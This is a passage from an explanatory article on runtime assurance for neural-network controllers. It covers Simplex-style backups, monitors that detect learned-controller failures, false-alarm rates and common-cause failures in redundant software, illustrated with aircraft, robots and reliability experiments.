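| An existing hand-written controller | 0.949 m/s | 0.734 m |

Simplex did its main job by keeping both networks within the one-metre limit, which each broke when run without the backup. It did so even for the network whose training the researchers had deliberately cut short.

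But the robot with Simplex was hardly faster than the backup alone, and it strayed further from the path. The dwell time probably explains much of this. At half a metre a second, the robot covers about 6 metres in the 12.45-second dwell time, and the straight sections between corners were only 7.5 or 10 metres long, so after each switch at a corner, the backup would have driven most of the way to the next one. On the curving track, where the monitor hardly intervened, the robot with Simplex was about 9 percent faster than the backup.

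The network compares even worse with the standard hand-written controller in the last row of the table. That controller drove almost twice as fast as the Simplex design and also stayed within a metre of the path. An engineer who wanted only a delivery robot would have used it, and would not have needed a network or a way to guard against the network's mistakes.

The results also show how a recoverable set can be wrong. The robot strayed as far as 0.936 metres, well beyond the simulated worst case of 0.681 metres. The random paths used in the simulations had no corners as sharp as those on the square track. The robot stayed within the limit only because there was room to spare.

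### Checking each plan instead of proving the backup

The designs described so far need a backup controller that engineers have verified in advance, and for many machines nobody knows how to verify one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) remove this requirement in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* by checking the backup's proposals while the machine is running.

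At each step, the complex controller proposes one command. The backup controller then works out a plan that starts with that command and ends in a state the system can safely stay in forever. For a car, the plan might be to follow the complex controller for one more step and then pull over and stop. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If the plan is safe, the monitor stores it and carries out its first command. If it isn't, or if the check takes too long, the monitor discards it and carries out the next command from the last plan that passed.

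The design is provably safe because the machine starts with a safe plan and the monitor replaces it only with another safe plan. The machine therefore always has a safe plan to follow, however badly the two controllers behave. Control also returns to the complex controller automatically, as soon as one of its commands leads to a plan that passes the monitor's check.

In one experiment, 12 simulated robots crossed a circle at the same time. The monitor rejected the proposed plan ten times, and the robots stayed at least 1.724 units apart, above the minimum allowed distance of 1.7.

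The other experiment used simulated F-16s that started around the edge of a circle and flew towards the centre at 807 feet a second. The complex controller sent each aircraft straight to the other side, so they would all have collided in the middle. Neural networks, which are usually the complex controller, served as the backup. They were compressed versions of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft whose original table of instructions filled hundreds of gigabytes. Researchers have mostly analysed that system with two aircraft, so Mehmood and colleagues had each aircraft run it against every other one and follow its advice about the nearest one.

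| Number of aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex, limit 1,500 feet |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

The networks alone kept four aircraft safe but sent them on long detours. Black-Box Simplex let them fly much straighter because it intervened only when a plan would have broken the limit. With 15 aircraft, they flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

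These results are impressive given that both controllers were unsafe, but the test conditions were favorable. The monitor predicted the aircraft's movements with the same model that the simulation used, so its predictions were perfect. In real flight, a margin of half a foot would not ensure safety. The robot experiment did include errors, and the extra calculations took only about two milliseconds, but the robots' equations were far simpler than an F-16's.

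Computing time would also be a problem. Their program simulated one aircraft about 55 times faster than real time on a laptop, and it made a new decision every two seconds. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could cover only about the next seven seconds of flight before each decision, which is probably too short to plan a turn and confirm that the aircraft are flying apart. Faster code or more processors would help. When a check ran late, the aircraft would still be safe on the last approved plan, but the complex controller would have less influence.

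Black-Box Simplex moves the need for trust from the backup to the monitor, which now has to predict the future correctly many times an hour. The architecture also needs a state that is safe to stay in forever. A car can stop and a group of aircraft can circle, but some machines have no such state.

### Retraining the network or altering its commands

In the basic design, switching to the backup does not correct the complex controller. A variant called Neural Simplex retrains a neural-network controller after it triggers a switch, so that it is less likely to repeat the mistake when it resumes control. Mehmood and colleagues point out that this variant still needs a backup that engineers have verified in advance.

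That backup also makes the retraining acceptable. Changing a network that has sole control of a machine would be reckless, since fixing one mistake may introduce another. In a Simplex design, the safety argument doesn't depend on the network, so engineers don't have to repeat it each time the network changes. But the retraining can cover only failures that the monitor caught.

A filter is a gentler alternative to switching. It leaves the complex controller in charge and changes its command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine in the recoverable set. In mathematical terms, it chooses the command u that minimises

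(u − u_c)²

where u_c is the complex controller's command, subject to the condition that the next state is recoverable.

Suppose the car travelling at 20 m/s has an electric motor that can speed it up or gently slow it immediately, while its full brakes still take half a second to engage. With 53 metres of clear road, the monitor described earlier would already have switched to full braking, because the complex controller might accelerate at 3 m/s². A filter would instead let the car accelerate at up to about 2.2 m/s². At 52 metres it would let the car hold its speed, and at 51 it would slow the car at about 2.2 m/s². The passengers might not notice anything, and there would be no jolt when the danger passed.

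Filters suit a controller that is mostly right but sometimes goes slightly too far. If the network is producing nonsense, a filter may keep the machine from crashing, but it won't guide the machine anywhere useful. In that case, it is better to switch to a backup controller with its own plan.

| Design | What happens at the limit | What engineers have to trust, besides the model and sensors |
|---|---|---|
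| Original Simplex | The backup takes over | The backup and the monitor |
| Black-Box Simplex | The machine follows the last approved plan | The monitor |
| Neural Simplex | The backup takes over and the network retrains | The backup and the monitor |
| Filter | The complex controller continues with an altered command | The filter |

### The F-16 that pulled itself out of a dive

The complex controller can also be a person. Sha's example is a hospital patient who presses a button for more morphine. Nobody can verify the patient, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. The F-16 fighter has a system that treats its pilot the same way.

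In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft rolled into a dive and fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice warned him to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio three times. At the third call, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in service since autumn 2014, took over, rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, according to Hobbs and colleagues.

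The backup here is a single manoeuvre, and the monitor's task is to start it while there is still enough height. The calculation resembles the one for the braking car. If an aircraft at speed V is diving at an angle γ and pulls up at n times the force of gravity g, it loses a height of roughly

h = V²(1 − cos γ) / ((n − 1)g)

before it levels off. For an illustrative dive of 45 degrees and a pull-up at 5 g, that is about 300 metres at 200 m/s and 670 metres at 300 m/s. The aircraft loses more height while it rolls upright.

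The monitor has to wait until almost the last moment at which the manoeuvre still works. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and a system that kept taking the controls from them would be dangerous or would tempt them to turn it off.

One rescue doesn't show how often the system succeeds, but avoiding the ground is a particularly favourable problem for a simple backup. An aircraft about to hit the ground nearly always needs the same manoeuvre, whatever its pilot was trying to achieve, so the computer can perform it without information about the mission. Control also passes from the pilot to the computer, whereas in most airliner failures the computers disengage and a surprised pilot has to handle the hard part.

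### Simplex around foundation models

Engineers are now considering the same design for machines that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as those for language and images. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda with a Simplex layer at its base. A foundation model might help a drone interpret a scene and choose a landing site, while a monitor and a verified backup control whether the drone can act on that choice.

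They describe this as separating capability from authority. The model can be as capable as its makers want, but its commands reach the motors only while certain conditions hold. The agenda combines the two methods of intervention. A filter handles single bad commands, and the backup takes over if the assumptions behind the arrangement fail. The backup can be less capable than the model, and might only brake, hover or slow down.

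The monitor needs something definite to check, such as the distance to a pedestrian, and the raw output of a neural network doesn't provide it. Zheng and colleagues therefore want the software to maintain an explicit description of the objects around the machine and how they relate to each other. But neural networks would help to produce that description. If they miss a pedestrian, the monitor will approve a path through the spot where the pedestrian is standing, and the backup may not stop either. This kind of common-cause failure is one of the main unsolved problems in the agenda.

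The agenda proposes research and does not test a finished system. Its examples are all physical machines, for which braking or hovering is at least a plausible safe action.

### What aviation standards ask for

Regulators already accept a limited version of the idea. In one of Sha's examples, an autopilot certified to the highest level takes steering commands from flight guidance software that is too complex to be certified to that level. The autopilot must keep the aircraft safe whatever commands it receives.

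ASTM, an industry standards body, first published F3269, its standard practice for runtime assurance, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft. It lets a developer use a function too complex to certify by the usual methods, provided that a monitor and a recovery function keep the aircraft within safe limits. The developer must build the monitor and recovery function with as much rigour as the possible harm demands. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a report for NASA, considers the approach as an alternative to the present system, in which regulators rely largely on how carefully a company developed its software.

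European and American guidance on AI is more general. In a 2024 paper on machine learning, the European regulator, EASA, asks developers to define the conditions in which a learned component is meant to work, monitor whether it is still in them, and reduce the remaining risk. In its roadmap of the same year, the FAA favours starting with lower-risk uses and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that continue. Neither document requires the Simplex architecture.

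Hobbs and colleagues think runtime assurance offers a near-term route to certifying autonomous controllers, and note that the protective part is generally easier to verify than the main controller. But they warn that it does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

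## Detecting that a learned controller has failed

When a 737 loses hydraulic pressure, a gauge shows the loss, and the control cables work even if no one reads the gauge. A neural network has no equivalent quantity to measure. If mud covers the camera a robot steers by, the network still turns each image into a steering command, which may look normal. A monitor therefore has to detect the failure from other evidence before a backup can take over.

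Monitors use four main kinds of evidence: the machine's physical state, how closely the inputs resemble the training data, whether several trained copies of the network agree, and whether a simpler model or a second sensor gives the same answer. Each kind misses failures that another would catch.

### Checking the machine's physical state

The easiest monitor to trust checks the machine's state and not the network. Like the monitor in the original Simplex design, it switches to the backup when the machine is about to leave the recoverable set. It works the same way whether the bad command came from a strange input, poor training or a broken processor.

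*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) simulated a robot whose steering was reversed for three seconds while it followed a path. In four series of 1,000 runs each, the monitor always switched soon enough to keep the robot within a metre of the path. This was the easiest case, because the simulated robot moved exactly as the monitor's model predicted.

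In one series, the robot was an average of 0.44 metres off its path when the monitor switched. The steering was wrong from the start, but this kind of monitor detects a fault only through its effect on the machine. It therefore needs accurate sensors and enough room for the machine to go off course before it detects the fault.

Engineers can also check a controller's behavior against written rules. *LabGuard* (2026) turns laboratory safety rules into checks on simulated robots that run under learned controllers. The checks intervened at a rate of 0.5 percent or less on every task and did not stop the robots from finishing their work. But they cover only the dangers that somebody thought to write down. For example, a robot that safely delivers a parcel to the wrong house has failed at its task, but it has exceeded no physical limit and probably broken no safety rule.

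### Tests for unfamiliar inputs

Networks tend to be less reliable on inputs unlike their training data, so a monitor can look for such inputs and raise an alarm before the machine does anything wrong. An engineer picks some properties of the input, such as the brightness of an image, and records their values across the training data. The monitor measures the same properties in each new input and rejects the input if any value is very rare in the training data.

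In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) added three monitors to a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during a landing approach. Without them, the network made a mistake on 20.2 percent of 2,212 synthetic pictures of runways that were not in its training data. The first monitor checked whether the aircraft was within the approach path the network was designed for. The second measured the picture's brightness, colour saturation, level of detail and number of edges. The third compared values inside the network with the values it had produced when it found runways correctly in training.

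Together, the monitors reduced the share of pictures with undetected mistakes from 20.2 to 10.5 percent. But they also rejected many pictures that the network had handled correctly, amounting to 31.1 percent of the total. The published figures allow a further calculation, which shows how well each monitor chose the pictures it rejected:

| Monitor | Share of all pictures rejected | Share of rejected pictures on which the network was wrong |
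|---|---|---|
| Approach path | 20.5% | 22% |
| Picture's appearance | 19.1% | 21% |
| Values inside the network | 10.6% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% |

A monitor that rejected pictures at random would score about 20 percent in the last column, so the first two monitors did little better than chance. The network handled many unusual pictures well and made many of its mistakes on ordinary ones. The approach-path check may still be worth keeping, since an aircraft outside that path should not be relying on the network anyway.

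The appearance test did better when the researchers spoiled the pictures. With heavy noise, the network was wrong on 82 percent of the pictures, and the test rejected every picture. With light noise, the test still rejected almost every picture, although the network was right on 68 percent. With a moderate frosted blur, the network was wrong on 39 percent, and the test caught fewer than a sixth of those mistakes. Dario and colleagues conclude that their monitors reject too many good pictures for safety-critical use.

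Tests for unfamiliar inputs are even less accurate when a robot is given a new task. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared failure detectors on a simulated robot arm whose network follows written instructions. Each detector's score was the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it let through, so guessing scores 0.5. One test that measured distance from the training examples scored 0.670 on familiar tasks but only 0.513 on new ones. The best test of this type fell from 0.758 to 0.639.

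Four measures of the network's own confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on both familiar and new tasks, so they were no help in detecting failure. Park and colleagues got better results from a detector trained on recorded failures as well as successes, but this requires first letting the robot fail often enough to collect those recordings.

### Disagreement among trained copies

Engineers can train the same network several times, starting from different random numbers each time. On familiar inputs, training pushes the copies towards similar answers. On unfamiliar inputs nothing does, so the answers tend to scatter. For three copies that predict the values v₁, v₂ and v₃, with an average of m, a simple measure of disagreement is

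U = |v₁ − m| + |v₂ − m| + |v₃ − m|

Predictions of 40, 41 and 42 give U = 2, while predictions of 10, 41 and 72 give U = 62. The monitor raises an alarm if U gets too large or fluctuates too much.

An early experiment on video streaming showed that what the copies predict matters a great deal. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) used Pensieve, a network that chooses the resolution for each four-second piece of a video. Pensieve had learned by trial and error to keep the resolution high while avoiding pauses and sudden changes. Its backup was a simple rule based on how much video the player has already downloaded.

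The researchers trained Pensieve on each of six sets of internet speed data and tested it on all six. Two sets were recorded on mobile networks in Norway and Belgium, and four were artificial. Pensieve always beat the simple rule when the training and test data came from the same set. In the 30 mismatched combinations, it usually did worse than the rule, and sometimes worse than choosing the resolution at random.

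They then tried three monitors, each of which switched to the simple rule when it detected trouble. One looked for unfamiliar internet speeds, another compared the resolutions that five copies of Pensieve would choose, and the third compared five networks' predictions of how well the rest of the video would play. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the alarm thresholds so that all three performed equally well on matched data. At those settings, each did better than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve alone, because some switches were unnecessary.

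On mismatched data, all three methods had better average scores than Pensieve, but comparing the chosen resolutions still averaged worse than choosing at random. The test for unfamiliar speeds had the best average and the best worst case. Comparing predictions of future performance gave the highest single score.

The copies of Pensieve disagreed even in normal conditions. Rotman and colleagues suspect this was because the copies had learned different but equally good strategies. The researchers therefore had to set a high threshold for disagreement, which caused the test to miss real problems. Each copy also took about eight hours to train, while the test for unfamiliar speeds took less than eight seconds.

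Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, searched for realistic conditions in which a learned controller does much worse than the best of several hand-written rules. They found conditions in which Pensieve and two other controllers did 43 to 64 percent worse. One of the three, Sage, decides how fast a computer should send data. On a fast link that occasionally lost data, it sent 94 percent less data than a standard hand-written method.

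Hè and colleagues turned what their search found into short rules that detect risky states and adjust the network's choice only in those states. The first round of rules closed 79 to 85 percent of the gap without harming normal performance. A monitor built this way depends on the search finding the right failures, although these rules also helped in difficult conditions that other search methods had produced.

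### Comparing the network with a simpler model or a second sensor

A monitor can also compute the network's answer by another method and compare the two results. An early example in aviation is an experimental Boeing system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the centreline of a runway. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes the system's network, which has about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The network uses pictures from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle between its heading and the centreline. A conventional controller then steers using these estimates.

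*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) describes an automatic search, in a flight simulator, for conditions that made Boeing's system fail. In some of them the aircraft left the runway. Retraining the network removed several of these failures, but the search may have missed others.

The avionics company Collins Aerospace built monitors around Boeing's system. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains that these monitors estimate the distance from the centreline in three ways. The preferred method adds up the sideways speed measured by GPS. If GPS is unavailable or has become less accurate, a conventional vision program looks for the painted line, and its answer can also correct the GPS estimate.

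If both fail, the monitors rely on acceleration measurements, which go wrong quickly. A constant error of only 0.01 m/s² grows in one minute to

½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres

The system uses the best available estimate to predict where the aircraft would end up if it had to stop. If that point is too far from the centreline, the system slows or halts the aircraft. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, so the aircraft halts on the runway less often. Another monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the training data and helps determine when the aircraft can return to normal speed.

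Collins tested the design with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning pictures and had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another was trained only on afternoon pictures and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened both times and kept the aircraft safe. These were demonstrations, and Cofer gives no rates for missed failures or false alarms. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has since demonstrated automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan in a project with the European regulator.

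A monitor that checks the network's estimate against a simpler one can't detect mistakes smaller than the simpler estimate's own error, and it misses any failure that affects both estimates in the same way. It also relies on an estimate that isn't always good enough to steer by, since otherwise the network would be unnecessary.

### A frozen camera and a dropped needle

In jobs where no second sensor measures the right thing, a monitor can compare what happens with what a model predicts. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to surgical robots that learned by imitating a human operator. Simulated robots picked up a needle and put a ring over a post, and real ones pulled back artificial tissue and inserted a small tube.

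Their monitor takes four recent camera pictures and the robot's next four commands. It then scores how well the picture that follows fits the motion it has learned from successful runs. They tested it on 320 failed runs and 80 successful ones, alongside other detectors:

| Detector | Failures caught | Successful runs with a false alarm | Dropped needles caught | Frozen cameras caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
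| Learned model of normal motion | 95.6% | 2.5% | 20 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Test for unfamiliar inputs | 61.9% | 2.5% | 12 of 20 | 1 of 10 |
| Disagreement among three copies | 32.2% | 2.5% | 19 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| General vision-language model | 17.8% | 16.2% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 |

Comparing the three copies worked well for detecting a dropped needle, but a frozen camera sent all of them the same old picture, so nothing caused them to disagree. The test for unfamiliar inputs usually missed the frozen camera too, because the picture looked normal even though it didn't change when the robot moved. The motion model caught this because it also had the commands. When Huang and colleagues removed the commands, it caught only two of ten frozen cameras. They point out that a simple dedicated check might be enough for a fault like this.

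With a camera mounted at the robot's wrist, the method detected 95.6 percent of failures, but with a fixed camera that viewed the whole scene, it detected 46.2 percent. With the wrist camera, it caught nearly all the failures that the researchers caused on purpose but only 87.8 percent of those that arose naturally. On average, the alarm came about a second after the failure began. That may be soon enough for a slow surgical robot, but a car at 20 m/s would travel 20 metres in that time.

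Published scores for failure detectors can also be misleading. In many tests, a successful run ends as soon as the robot finishes, while a failed run continues until time runs out. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that successful runs in one such test took a median of 13 planning steps and failed ones took 28. Step count alone separated the two perfectly. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing only runs that are still going at the same step. Until they check older results for it, very high scores deserve some suspicion.

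### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose that a monitor checks a network ten times a second and raises a false alarm only once in 100,000 checks. There are 36,000 checks in an hour, so the monitor raises

36,000 / 100,000 = 0.36 false alarms an hour

Suppose also that the network fails once in 1,000 hours and the monitor always detects the failure. In those 1,000 hours, the monitor switches to the backup about 361 times, and 360 of those switches are needless.

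The share of alarms that are real falls as the network gets better. Huang and colleagues' robot failed to insert the tube in 6 of 20 undisturbed runs. At that failure rate, about 94 percent of alarms will be real if their monitor performs as it did overall. If engineers improve the robot until it fails once in 1,000 runs, only about one alarm in 27 will be real, even though the monitor performs just as well.

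The obvious response is to raise the threshold for an alarm. For false alarms to be no more common than real ones in the first example, the monitor could raise only one in 36 million checks. Suppose that its scores in normal running follow a bell curve, and that a failure typically raises the score by five standard deviations:

| False alarms | Threshold, in standard deviations | Chance of catching the failure on any one check |
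|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 checks | 4.26 | 77% |
| 1 in 36 million checks | 5.43 | 33% |

The stricter threshold makes alarms believable but misses the failure on most checks. It is also hard to set. Huang and colleagues used the highest score from 19 successful runs. If the next successful run is like those, it has a one in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of them, so the false-alarm rate should be at most 5 percent. Limiting the rate to one run in 1,000 by the same method would take 999 successful runs.

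A simpler method is to require several alarms in a row, as Rotman and colleagues did in their video player. Two pictures taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so whatever caused one false alarm will often cause a second. If half of the false alarms last until the next check, requiring two in a row only reduces them from 0.36 an hour to 0.18. The rule would eliminate nearly all of them if they were independent.

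The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm a needless switch does. In the example, the monitor is worth having if a missed failure does more than 360 times as much harm as a needless switch. A video player that switches needlessly shows a slightly worse picture for a while, so frequent false alarms are acceptable. An aircraft that stops needlessly on a runway may be in the way of one that is landing. Collins's intermediate step of slowing down makes a false alarm less harmful without raising the threshold.

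An operator who works eight-hour shifts with this monitor gets about three false alarms a shift and waits, on average, 125 shifts for a real one. By then, ignoring the alarm has been the right response hundreds of times. An operator who can switch the monitor off may well do so, which leaves the machine unprotected when the network does fail. A less sensitive monitor can therefore be safer if operators leave it on.

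### Whether a monitor must be as capable as the controller

An objection to the whole approach is that a monitor seems to need to compute the correct steering to check the network's, and a monitor that could do that could steer the machine itself. Cofer raises a version of this problem when he asks whether monitors and backups can be easier to verify than the network they protect.

Control engineers argue that the monitor only has to detect danger, not find the best action. Hobbs and colleagues point out that a safety check can ignore the controller's other objectives, so it does not get harder as the controller becomes more complex. In Mehmood and colleagues' Black-Box Simplex, for example, the monitor checks plans but never makes them.

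*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a later Collins project on avoiding other aircraft that divides the work in a similar way. A neural network and a backup planner each propose a route. A separate program predicts where both aircraft will go and selects one of the two routes. Finding a good route around traffic and bad weather is difficult, but checking whether two predicted paths come too close takes only some geometry.

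The answer holds when engineers can define danger by quantities they can measure and predict, such as height above the ground or distance from another aircraft, and when the machine still has time to escape. The F-16's ground-collision system meets these conditions.

The answer is much weaker when the network's job is to interpret camera images. No simple formula can determine whether a picture contains a runway, and Dario and colleagues' monitors had difficulty detecting the network's errors. Zheng and colleagues want perception networks to report "unknown" when they are too uncertain, but that requires a reliable measure of uncertainty, which brings back the problem of detecting when the network is wrong. Huang and colleagues' monitor worked well, but it was itself a neural network trained on the same demonstrations as the robot's controller. The objection is largely right in that case,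 because a second complicated network was needed to judge the first.

A monitor that detects only physical danger also can't detect that the machine is doing the wrong job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave simulated vehicles faulty high-level commands and found that safety checks were not enough to keep them on their missions. A car can change lanes safely and still be in the wrong lane for its exit. The framework therefore checks each command against the mission before the car acts on it, which is possible only if somebody can state the mission precisely enough for a program to check.

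## How much reliability a simpler backup adds

A monitor that detects every failure is no use if the backup has failed too. A backup's value depends on how often it fails, and above all on whether it tends to fail at the same time as the main controller.

### Sha's model of complexity and effort

Many people believe that software becomes more robust if several teams build it in different ways. Sha questioned this in his 2001 paper. His model starts from three postulates: more complex software is harder to make reliable, the last few bugs are much harder to find than the early ones, and every project has a limited budget. The University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of course slides adapted from Sha's own, gives a formula that fits what he assumes about complexity and bugs:

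R = exp(−kCt/E)

R is the probability that a component runs for a time t without failing, C is its complexity, E is the effort its makers put into it, and k is a scaling constant. Doubling the complexity doubles the failure rate, while doubling the effort halves it, so each further improvement takes more effort than the last. When engineers build several versions on a limited budget, each version gets only part of E.

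In the slides' example, a component lasts ten years on average. The probability that it survives 15 years is exp(−1.5), or 0.22. An engineer could instead install three versions that vote, which work as long as at least two of them do. If each survives with probability r, the voting system survives with probability

3r² − 2r³

which is only 0.13 after 15 years. By then each version has more likely failed than not, so the majority has probably failed too. Voting helps only while r is above one half, which in this example means the first seven years.

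The engineer could also pair the component with a backup a tenth as complex. The backup survives 15 years with probability exp(−0.15), or 0.86. If the system works as long as either part does, it survives with probability

1 − (1 − 0.22)(1 − 0.86) = 0.89

The same formulas give the other figures in this table:

| Design | Survives 1 year | Survives 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| One component | 0.90 | 0.22 |
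| Three voting versions, each with a full budget | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Three voting versions sharing one budget | 0.83 | Less than 0.001 |
| One component and a simple backup, each with a full budget | 0.999 | 0.89 |
| One component and a simple backup sharing one budget equally | 0.996 | 0.75 |

The 0.89 is slightly high because the calculation gives the backup a full budget of its own. Even when the two parts share one budget, the system is more than three times as likely as the single component to last 15 years.

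Most of that reliability comes from the backup. With a full budget and no complex component, the backup would survive 15 years with probability 0.86, so an engineer who cared only about survival could leave the complex component out. That component is there to improve performance. The slides compare this to power steering, which makes steering easy but must still let the driver steer when the power fails. The 737's elevators work on the same principle.

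*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports Sha's conclusion that one well-funded version is almost always more reliable than three that share the same budget. In Sha's model, however, the three versions are more reliable for about the first five months, and on a ten-hour flight the single version would fail more than 300 times as often.

The formula is an assumption, since nobody has shown that a program a tenth as complex fails a tenth as often. The calculation for the backup also assumes that the switch between the two parts is perfect. With a perfect switch, the system has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in its first year. If the switch misses one failure in ten, the chance rises to about 1 in 100, and almost all of that risk comes from the switch.

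All the figures for more than one component rest on a further assumption, that the components fail independently.

### Failures that happen together

Suppose that a safety system has two channels, either of which can do the job, and that each fails on one demand in 1,000. A demand is an occasion when the system has to act. If the channels fail independently, both fail on one demand in a million. But suppose that a fraction β of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. With p for the failure probability of one channel, the probability that both fail is about

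βp + ((1 − β)p)²

| Share of failures in common | Both channels fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 demand in 1,000,000 | |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times as often |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 | 51 times as often |
| 20% | 1 in 5,000 | 200 times as often |

At 5 percent, the second channel still makes failures 20 times rarer. But removing every fault that the channels don't share would lower the remaining failure rate by less than 2 percent, because nearly all of those failures come from shared faults.

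Single events have disabled every hydraulic system on an aircraft. Japan Airlines Flight 123, a 747, lost all four of its systems when its rear bulkhead burst. On 19 July 1989, a fan disk in the tail engine of United Airlines Flight 232, a DC-10, broke apart and disabled all three hydraulic systems. If the DC-10's systems had failed independently, each on one flight in 10,000, all three would have been expected to fail together on one flight in a trillion.

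The United crew steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. Dennis Fitch, a DC-10 instructor who was travelling as a passenger and had studied the Japan Airlines crash, helped them. The aircraft broke up on landing, but more than 180 of the 296 people on board survived. Although nobody had designed the engines as a backup for steering, they could act as one because they produced thrust without hydraulic pressure.

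A fourth hydraulic system with pipes in the same part of the tail might well have failed with the others. Control cables need no fluid, but they can also break if they run through the damaged area, so a backup that works on a different principle has to be in a different place too. In March 1974, a cargo door failed on a Turkish Airlines DC-10, and the cabin floor collapsed and severed the flight controls. All 346 people on board died.

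Identical copies of a program are more likely to fail together than identical pumps, because pumps wear out at different times while copies of a program fail on the same input. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023), a review from Britain's defence laboratory Dstl, collects examples, including the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket. The rocket had two navigation units running the same software. The active unit shut down when a number grew too large for it to handle, but the backup had already shut down moments earlier for the same reason.

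In June 2020, all three primary flight control computers on a China Airlines A330 failed almost simultaneously as it touched down at Taipei. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes. The pilots braked by hand and stopped about 30 feet before the end of the runway. Airlines had flown more than 8.7 million flights with the same software and had never seen the problem.

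In another of their cases, every computer on a military aircraft failed and restarted as the aircraft passed the speed of sound. Its momentum and mechanical controls kept it flying in the meantime, and the pilot did not notice.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

The obvious remedy is to have different people write the programs. N-version programming, the usual form of this, runs several separately written programs and takes a majority vote on their outputs. In the 1980s, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently.

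For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use. They reported that the programs were individually very reliable but failed together substantially more often than expected.

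Six programs never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. For three voting programs, the average was 0.00004. Voting therefore made failures about 17 times rarer. But if the programs had failed independently, the rate for three would have been roughly

3 × 0.0007² ≈ 0.0000015

so the voting programs failed about 27 times as often as independence predicts.

Many of the students' faults looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but they caused failures on the same inputs. Some inputs were hard to handle, and different programmers got them wrong in different ways.

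Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard and that each of two programs fails on a tenth of those and never on the rest. Each program then fails once in 1,000 inputs. On a hard input, they fail independently, so both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1. Over all inputs, that makes

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as one would get by multiplying the overall failure rates. A learned controller and its backup can have the same problem. Fog or an unusual junction is likely to be hard for both.

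Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had used a casual process and student programmers. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' own published experiments, and that the critics had never tested whether failures were independent. A NASA group tested this with 20 programs from four universities, using a process close to the one the critics recommended, and also found that failures were not independent. Voting among the programs reduced the average failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

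One critic argued that a voting system has failed only if a majority of its programs agree on a wrong answer, because the system can detect the disagreement if their wrong answers differ. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard, any program could be made perfectly reliable by making it always stop. They are right about an aircraft in flight, which needs an answer. The critic has a better case for a machine with a safe state, such as a delivery robot, which can stop whenever its programs disagree.

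Later evidence also suggests that separate programs add less reliability than one would hope. Ashmore and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis of more than 36,000 programs submitted to a programming website. Faults varied more when the programs were written in different languages, but using several versions helped less as the individual versions became more reliable.

Programmers with the same training and reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way, according to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). An engineer who asks one AI model to write both a controller and its backup probably runs the same risk.

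Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most demanding systems, testing cannot determine whether failures are independent. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, a tester needs about three billion hours without a failure, which would take more than 340,000 years on one machine.

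### Sizewell B and a backup that may be perfect

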